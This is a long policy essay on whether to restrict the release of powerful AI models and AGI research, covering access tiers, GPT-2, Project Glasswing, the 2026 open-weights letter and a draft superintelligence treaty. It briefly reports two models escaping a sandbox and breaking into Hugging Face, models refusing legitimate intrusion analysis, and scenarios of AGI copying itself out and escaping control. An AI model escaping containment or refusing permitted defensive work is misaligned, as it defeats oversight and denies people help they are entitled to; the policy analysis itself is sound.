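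The value of delaying a release by a few months may vary greatly between fields. Amodei worries that models could help attackers quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, a delay that short would do little to protect against biological attacks, which is an argument for restricting the dangerous ability for much longer.

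### Weighing misuse against use

Restricting a model also takes something away from people who would have used it well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and offer a way of estimating it with two ratios:

- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use.
- The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm which a restriction prevents, divided by the share of legitimate value which it destroys.

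The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage by which a restriction cuts misuse, divided by the percentage by which it cuts legitimate use. (The paper's prose inverts the ratio at one point, but its equation has it this way.) Multiplying this by the ratio of harm from misuse to value from legitimate use gives the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value lost. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it. For example, if misuse of a model does $1 of harm for every $10 of good from legitimate use, a restriction has to cut misuse by more than ten times the percentage by which it cuts legitimate use.

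This is hard to achieve by limiting access, as Anderljung and Hazell admit. When someone opens an account, nobody knows what they will do with it, whereas a bank that sees a suspicious transfer has much more evidence. Societies mostly deal with crime by catching criminals rather than withholding tools. For phishing aimed at a particular victim, Anderljung and Hazell, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, think the best defence may be to scan incoming messages.

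Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability are warranted when later defences are not good enough, the possible harm is large, and the capability can be restricted without losing much legitimate use. Their best example is the drug-discovery model that researchers altered so that it proposed toxic molecules. Protecting a population against a novel nerve agent is very hard after someone has made it, and the harm could be severe. A developer could restrict such a model with little effect on most drug researchers by hosting it, blocking any output above a certain level of predicted toxicity, and approving exceptions for people working on antidotes.

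Restricting release has limits even here, because the researchers built their model from public data and software, and a capable group could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is still worthwhile, but they suspect that having chemical suppliers screen orders matters more.

### A worked release decision

In an example with invented numbers, a model brings its legitimate users $20 billion of benefit a year, and publishing its weights would add a 2% chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. This is the marginal risk of release, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and models. Keeping the model on a monitored service would remove that risk but lose 10% of the benefit, perhaps because some hospitals can't send their data to an outside company.

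The expected damage from open release is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion a year. Restriction costs 10% of $20 billion, which is also $2 billion a year. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the Value Ratio is 0.1 and the Targetedness Ratio is 10, so their product is 1. The totals stay equal however long the restriction lasts, because each extra year adds $2 billion to both. A delay has a net benefit only if defenders use it to reduce the harm that follows release.

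| Restriction | Expected harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, with no effect on later harm | $2 billion | $2 billion | None |
| Five years, with no effect on later harm | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| One year, which halves the risk for the three years after release | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| One year, but criminals steal the weights after six months | $1 billion | $2 billion | A loss of $1 billion |

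The row in which the risk halves should include only improvements that the delay makes possible. If defenders would have fixed the same flaws in the same year even with the weights public, the later risk would be 1% either way and the delay would achieve nothing. A head start could help because, without one, defenders would spend part of the year cleaning up after attacks, and intruders might stay hidden in systems they had already entered. But publishing the weights would let many more defenders use the model.

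The result also depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the added chance of an attack were 0.2% a year, restriction would cost ten times what it saved, and nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of ten. A 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in damage also averages $2 billion a year, but a society could reasonably pay more to avoid it because the larger loss would be much harder to recover from.

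A less costly restriction would be justified by a smaller added risk. If the monitored service cost users only 2% of the benefit, or $400 million a year, restriction would be worthwhile at any added risk above 0.4%. Supporters of restriction therefore have good reason to look for forms that most users would barely notice.

### Services, tiers and tests

According to Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), a developer that hosts its model for users has to limit what they may do with it and stop them from modifying it to get around those limits. Each control is of little use without the other, because users who can modify the model can train away a rule against writing malware, and a model that nobody can modify is still dangerous if it writes malware for anyone who asks. Under this arrangement, users lose some privacy and some freedom to adapt the model, and they depend on the developer to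 keep offering it.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safer. They expect open download to remain appropriate for most systems. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Another option is a sandbox where researchers can experiment with the model without obtaining its weights. They also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier, and accept that it might be safest to withhold those from most of the world.

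The sandbox seems much safer than the vetted download, because a researcher who has the weights can leak them. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must produce credible evidence that the risks are manageable. That is demanding, particularly since there is no common standard for such evidence, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge.

In his July 2026 statement, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory tests before release, but only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether the model does what the people responsible for it intend). The alignment tests address loss of control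 as well as misuse. He adds that the tests would need to be global, so China would have to agree to them.

His greatest fear, however, is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. Restricting release would not help with that, since such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He proposes tighter controls on advanced chips to address this threat.

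Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its tests. MacCarthy, who also opposes a general ban, argues that mandatory reviews are effective only if governments prohibit the models that fail. If MacCarthy is right, Amodei's position implies that some models should never have their weights published, though the reason would be what they can do rather than their openness.

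Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and measure what the model does without them. Executive Order 14110 took a similar approach when it counted models that someone could easily modify to have a dangerous ability. Testing this way is a better reply to the objection that testing is pointless when anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards than MacCarthy's, which is that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too. His reply is true but not very reassuring.

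Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in restricting release. Axios reports that after the company declined to sign an open letter supporting open weights, critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. The accusation doesn't show that he is wrong about the risks, but it is a good reason to have someone other than a developer run the tests.

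### Keeping AGI from everyone

The AI Frontiers essay calls the release of AGI into the world "one of the most irresponsible actions in history", whether a company publishes the weights deliberately or lets them leak.

Part of the argument is that any widely available AGI would soon lose its safeguards, putting criminals, terrorists and rogue states on an equal footing with governments. The essay compares this to sending top American experts on nuclear technology and viruses to share their knowledge with North Korea. Defenders would have AGI too, but the United States and its allies already have plenty of experts, so they would gain less. This is fairly persuasive about knowledge but less so about labour, since governments could afford to run far more copies than criminals. "Equal footing" is therefore too strong, though a small group could still gain a great deal.

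But the essay puts more weight on loss of control. It describes an AGI that stops obeying anyone, earns money, copies and improves itself, and spreads like an invasive species until it replaces humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Keeping the weights private only partly addresses this, since a sufficiently capable system might copy them out of the developer's computers. The essay also expects AGI to displace people from work and decision-making even if developers keep it largely under control. It concludes that nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely control it, which is a restriction on research.

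The risk of misuse alone would justify weaker restrictions, namely withholding the weights and limiting dangerous uses for as long as the model gave attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere. It would not rule out a hosted AGI with effective safeguards, if anyone could build them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. It was not very reliable, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Still, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, along with the training code and data.

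OpenAI called this an experiment. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. In May it adopted staged release, publishing a somewhat larger version and sharing the two largest with partners who worked on AI and security. It published the second largest in August and the full model in November.

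The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

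By August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI*. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to publish the full model.

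The restriction probably contributed little to the lack of misuse, given that replicas existed and the smaller version was already convincing. More likely, GPT-2 wasn't much use to criminals. The delay did allow some research, including a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The delay was not structured access in Shevlane's sense, because OpenAI was only deciding when to publish the weights and did not offer the public a controlled way to use the full model in the meantime.

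### Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this general-purpose model was so skilled at coding and reasoning that it could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it.

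Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Project Glasswing began with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Critics doubted that the model's abilities were so unusual. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a rival security system, tested small open-weight and other cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that all eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. However, he had already isolated the relevant code, so the models did not have to search for it, and most of those he retested also wrongly reported the flaw in code where it had been fixed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities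 overstated?* makes a similar objection and cites an experiment in which even leading models missed the flaws without hints.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) takes a middle position on the public evidence. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to exploit known flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. In curl, which is heavily audited software, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

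Attackers need working exploits, while defenders can often repair a flaw without writing one. Withholding a model that can write exploits therefore hinders attackers more than defenders, although exploits help defenders confirm that a flaw is real.

It is more doubtful that defenders made good use of the delay. In its first update on the project, Anthropic said that by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all the findings, and calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Those findings include many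 that no human has checked, so the percentages make the project look worse than it was. Still, repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, and a longer delay would have helped mainly if more people had been available to make the repairs.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* criticizes the lack of fixes and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Some secrecy was necessary because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it also meant that outsiders had to take much of the case for withholding the model on trust. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises the further problem that one company was deciding which infrastructure got protection first. If the company overlooked a hospital's software, the people harmed would have had no say. A government could make such decisions instead, as the United States did when it applied export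 controls to general models that June, but it might not make them well.

The complete restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that safeguards must block attacks without blocking the very similar work of defenders. The company may have solved this problem quickly or settled for a lower standard, and outsiders had little way to tell which. By October Anthropic was offering security professionals three tiers of access, depending on their work. Instead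 of withholding a whole model, it now limited certain uses of its models to people who could show a professional need for them.

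## The case for open release

Supporters of open release would object that this arrangement lets a private company decide who counts as a security professional. They think general models should be widely available, developers should be free to publish the weights, and the law should punish people who use a model to do harm instead of limiting everyone's access in advance. Many accept that some future model might be too dangerous to publish, but they want much better evidence before anyone acts on that possibility.

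### The open letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying an American model by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Moonshot published K3's full weights on 27 July, according to *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

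Three days before that, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They expect open weights to increase competition and make customers less dependent on a single supplier. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a common technique and want narrower laws against unlawful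 copying.

The signatories welcome rigorous testing, and none promises to publish its own best model, so their case is more modest than one for publishing everything.

Reports of OpenAI's position that week conflicted. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the biggest names missing from the letter. That was correct on the day, since none of the three is on the launch copy that Nvidia hosts. But OpenAI had signed by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. The final copy on Microsoft's website lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic, whose chief executive responded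 with his call for mandatory tests. More than 270 organisations had signed when Microsoft closed the list.

OpenAI's signature is fairly easy to reconcile with its warnings. Its spokesperson had told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness", and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. A company can want such a framework and still oppose premature restrictions.

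The length of the list is weak evidence that open release is safe. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more models are in use.

### Access for defenders and researchers

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated software environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit the same as launching one. The company then switched to a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which helped it work out how the intrusion happened.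 The intrusion was closer to loss of control than to misuse, but the investigators would have needed the same help if a criminal had broken in.

Researchers usually need a model's weights to examine how it works internally or to find out whether its safeguards survive further training. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

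The best reply is that a developer can give defenders the capable model with fewer safeguards that they need without publishing it. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals are an attempt at this. But vetting takes time, and the victim of an intrusion may need help the same day, perhaps without sending its records to another company. Vetting also favours organisations that already have security staff, since a small hospital without them may not know that it can apply.

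The argument therefore works well for models about as capable as the ones attackers can already get. Publishing a far more capable model gives attackers the new ability on the same day as defenders, while vetted access serves most defenders without giving it to attackers. Whether that matters depends on who gains more from the ability. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mainly for defense. This is an encouraging precedent, though a tool that finds flaws helps an attacker less than a model that also writes the exploits and runs the attack. The precedent is a poor guide to biology, where defenders cannot send everyone a patch.

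### Concentration of power

The more general an AI system is, the more control over it resembles political power. A company with the only good chess program would matter little to people outside chess, but a company with the only system that could do most jobs could decide which businesses, newspapers and armies got help, and on what terms. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI: if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI superpower".

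Musk's reasoning is incomplete because weights are of little use without the chips to run them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, access to computing power matters more. Influence would then roughly follow existing wealth and political power. That would be far from equal, though it may be better than letting whichever laboratory gets lucky decide the future.

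Bostrom also describes how openness would help a small group take over if computing power were plentiful and only one idea were missing. If every group had to make all the discoveries itself, large groups would have a disproportionate advantage. If they all shared their work, each group's chance of having the last idea would be roughly proportional to its size. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and competes with ten independent groups of ten. If chances rise with the square of a group's size, the large laboratory finds the idea first about 91% of the time. If chances are proportional to size, it does so half the time, and one of the small groups does so the other half.

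Another difficulty is that open weights limit a company's power over its customers much more than a state's power over its people, because governments can download the weights too. A repressive state with large data centres could use a published model to watch its citizens, who would have the same model but far less computing power.

A government could also limit a company's power by requiring it to serve customers on equal terms, or by letting an independent body decide who gets access. But these remedies depend on officials whom the company may influence and who might abuse the power themselves. A downloaded copy keeps working even if both the company and the government want it to stop, which makes it useful to dissidents and criminals alike. The argument from power still holds, but as a case for dispersing control, which open weights only partly achieve.

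### Many users and few attackers

Kapoor and Narayanan object to release restrictions partly because such restrictions burden developers who have not attacked anyone and users, most of whom want help with ordinary work. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, the more of these three features it has: it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

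Advocates of open release cite two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, for fear that criminals would use it to hide their communications. Courts and officials eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

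The bomb-making law is a good model of what supporters of open release want, since it punishes a harmful use and leaves the information available. Such laws work best when the police can identify offenders, potential offenders fear punishment, and society can recover from the crimes that happen anyway. Fraud mostly meets these conditions, but an engineered pandemic does not, because convicting the person who started it would do little to help its victims.

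The number of users who benefit is also not enough to justify open release, because a single attack could do more harm than open release does good for all of them. Under a restriction, these users lose only the difference in value between open weights and the best restricted alternative. That difference is small for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, but larger for someone who has to run a model inside a drone, where, as Brookings notes, even a delay of tens of milliseconds can be unacceptable. The argument from the number of users is convincing when the possible harms are limited in size, but not when a model would add substantially to the risk of a catastrophe.

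### Users who move to foreign models

Two days before the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, 179 startups published one of their own. According to Huxiu, nearly half of the startups surveyed had built their products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories warned that a complete ban would put many companies out of business.

The argument about foreign competition applies mainly to a rule against publishing American models, rather than to a ban on Chinese ones. If American developers could not publish weights, users who wanted them would choose foreign models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned in *Policy Approaches* that investment and talent might also move to more permissive countries. If those countries kept publishing similar models, the risks would remain whatever the United States did.

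The Brookings article compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home. The comparison is reasonable as a point about competition, but it leaves out the main security worry, which is that a model, unlike a car, could help its user break into a power grid.

A better reply to the argument is that publishing an American model also gives it to foreign developers and armies. If the model is well ahead of its rivals, users have no equivalent to switch to, and publishing it would help those rivals catch up. The argument is therefore strong against restricting a model no better than Kimi K3, but weak against restricting a much better one. Even in the first case, it might support an agreement with China rather than open release.

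### Resilience over limiting the spread of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a more systematic case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and because they expect its economic effects to take decades as companies develop products and change how they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. Electricity did little for measured productivity until factory owners had redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

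Slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new ability without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their later essay. They base their case about misuse instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on a comparison of two strategies.

The first strategy, nonproliferation, limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it makes society fragile. If people all rely on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if the main defence is that attackers lack a model, a single theft or technical breakthrough removes that defence.

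They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and to keep functioning when it occurs. Some of their measures would help under almost any view of AI:

- early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, with AI doing part of the work
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials

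They would also promote competition through open releases, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible for most policies, but hard to do with open weights because nobody can recall them after release.

Governments can also pursue both nonproliferation and resilience, since delaying a release can give people time to become more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, and wrote in 2026 that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they expected any gap between the best models and publicly available ones to last a few months at most, so they considered the defensive work more urgent. The slow repairs during Project Glasswing support their view that this work is urgent. The work also seems to be slow for political reasons, since it requires many agencies and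 organisations to cooperate, and the US government is not very good at that. This somewhat weakens the case for preferring resilience, because even if well-run resilience is better than badly run nonproliferation, the resilience we would actually get may not be.

The premise that AI is normal has also become harder to defend in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and expected developers to find dangerous behaviour in less important settings first. The intrusion at Hugging Face seems to have begun in OpenAI's own sandbox, yet it affected another company. However, one can reject the premise and keep some of the policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that because AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defenders while adversaries improve their attacks.

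### Short-term and long-term openness

Bostrom's conclusions about openness depend on the time frame, and they apply only partly to weights because he mostly means openness about code and scientific ideas. In the short term, he thinks sharing existing work is good because more people can use it at little extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, companies might invest less if competitors could copy their discoveries, but sharing would also reduce duplicated effort. He tentatively expects that a developer that chooses to share more of its basic research would speed up progress, and that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

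The long-term analysis concerns two problems raised by AI at or above human level. The control problem is how to make such systems do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever has them uses them for the common good.

Openness would probably make the control problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. Suppose a leading developer has a working system and needs six more months to make it safe. If the developer is a year ahead, it has time to do this. If ten others are a month behind, one of them will probably go ahead without the safety work. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. On the other hand, openness would let outsiders find mistakes that a developer is inclined to overlook, but Bostrom thinks developers can get much of this benefit by sharing safety techniques and plans without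 sharing everything else.

Openness has a mixed effect on the political problem. It makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits, but also less likely that the world will be able to coordinate, which could be disastrous if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence. On balance, Bostrom thinks these competitive effects would increase the risk of an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might still favour openness, because faster progress could let more of them live to benefit from advanced AI.

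One compromise is to be open now and closed later. Bostrom notes that this would keep many of the early benefits of openness but give up one of the main reasons for it. A developer's openness today does not guarantee that it will share power later if it can stop sharing when its systems become powerful.

### The American government's advice in 2024

The NTIA reviewed open weights for the Biden administration and, on 30 July 2024, advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024). In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence about marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be.

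It proposed a procedure for changing course. For each serious risk, the government would choose early-warning indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. If a model crossed the thresholds and its marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits, officials should consider intervening. They could restrict the weights or act elsewhere, for example by controlling the physical materials an attacker would need.

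The agency paid particular attention to what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between closed models gaining an ability and open ones matching it. Restrictions work best then, because an ability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it. By this reasoning, the government should have started deciding what to do about open models with strong hacking abilities no later than April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

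The recommendation was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it has limited authority today because it concerned much weaker systems and left others to set most of the thresholds. The NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. Monitoring is a poor substitute for restriction if officials have a few months to act and need a year.

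### Open release of a full AGI

The argument from concentrated power would be stronger for a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work than it is today. A ruler or chief executive who wants to do something outrageous currently needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse or talk to journalists. An AGI could replace many of those people. But it would also make computing power more valuable, since each chip could do skilled work, so publishing the weights would still leave much of the new power with whoever owned the data centres.

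Defenders would still need access, and large organisations could afford to run more copies than most attackers. In cybersecurity, open release might therefore favour defence in the long run, although the first months could be very bad for organisations that were slow to use the system. There is less reason for optimism in biology, where people would still need to be vaccinated however many copies defenders ran. The benefits for ordinary users would be enormous, but most people could get them through a hosted service, and the possible harms would have grown too. The worry about foreign models would matter only if another country had published a comparable system or was about to.

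These arguments do not address loss of control. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough chips could run the AGI without restraints or modify it in ways that made it less reliable. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* warns that open research risks letting "the most careless person in the world" set the pace, and this seems at least as true of a finished system. Other copies might not keep a dangerous one in check because, as Bostrom warns, systems with the same design may share the same flaw. People who expect AGI to remain a controllable tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can give this risk less weight. Anyone who does not expect that has a reason to object to building the system at all, even if nobody plans to release it.

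## The case for restricting research directed at AGI

People who object to building AGI at all argue that any rule about release comes too late. In their view, an AGI would be dangerous as soon as it existed, and sooner or later its weights would leak or rival developers would learn the methods that produced it. Nobody could then recall the weights or the methods, so they think the safest time to stop an AGI is before anyone has built it.

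### From products to research

A developer can guard a model's weights, which are a large file, but methods spread through papers and through employees who change jobs. Rivals can also rediscover methods, sometimes knowing little more than that someone has succeeded. Even perfect security for the weights would only help until another developer caught up.

Research methods are also harder to use in an attack than model weights are. The 2024 US policy on biological research concentrated on work whose results someone could misapply with little or no modification. A paper on making a flu virus spread between mammals might well fit that description, but a paper on training general models more cheaply does not, because its reader would still need data, engineers and thousands of chips to produce a model that could be misused. The dual-use argument therefore applies to research, but less strongly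 than to a finished model.

There is still a practical reason to act early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to monitor how people ran it, which would be more intrusive.

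Loss of control could happen without a release or theft, because a system with the ability to escape human control, one of the dangerous capabilities listed in Executive Order 14110, might do so during testing. Someone who thinks this is likely has a reason to stop the research even if the developer could keep out every thief and terrorist.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people could do so safely. They think this might take decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Although it is their main target, they also want to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research,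 since such an AGI might quickly produce something much more capable.

The draft limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the upper limit, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

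Computing limits alone would not last, because researchers keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. A group could then use unmonitored equipment to train, in about a week, a system that the treaty was supposed to forbid.

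Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limits from weakening.

Article VIII of the draft contains the restriction. It covers research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

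- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would bring superintelligence significantly closer or dramatically reduce the computing required
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, for example across many scattered machines, or for getting round the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A chip has no abilities of its own, but the bans cover chip research because a more efficient chip does the same work with less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

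The draft divides restricted research into two grades. Researchers may do *controlled* research if their government monitors it and makes it available for international review. Governments must prevent *prohibited* research, and must not help with it elsewhere by funding, teaching or publishing it. The draft lists these forms of help at length so that nobody can evade the ban by splitting a project between countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

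Article VIII leaves the grading of research to the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body, on which each member country has a representative. The division could also redefine restricted research as the field changed. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would sit above the technical body.

The draft allows and encourages work on specific applications, provided it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate models and robots for particular tasks.

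Some flexibility is unavoidable, because nobody can list in advance all the discoveries that would matter. But it means researchers couldn't tell from the text alone whether an experiment is legal. Because national agencies would punish violations, the division would in effect decide what researchers could be taken to court for, and it could later change those decisions.

One important part of the draft is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously help much towards superintelligence, so it was enough to control the training of new ones. A year later Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, observed that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with Claude Code, its own programming tool. A treaty signed today would probably have to restrict how people use existing models, and Scher and colleagues warned that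 monitoring such use might become impossible as models improved.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prohibit systems that combine high autonomy (they can act independently), high generality (they can do many kinds of task), and high intelligence (they do them well). He describes a system with all three properties as AGI, and as full AGI if it matches or exceeds the best humans in each.

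He calls systems that lack at least one of the properties Tool AI, and he wants more of them. He would accept a program that designs proteins better than any chemist but can do nothing else, or a knowledgeable general assistant that needs constant human direction. Both would leave people in charge, whereas a system with all three properties could replace them.

Aguirre would enforce the restrictions mainly through hard caps on the computing used to train and run a system. The training cap limits how capable a system can become, and the running cap limits how fast it can operate. Developers would have to account for all the computing they used. He would write the caps into law and build them into AI chips, using security features like those in modern phones. He considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

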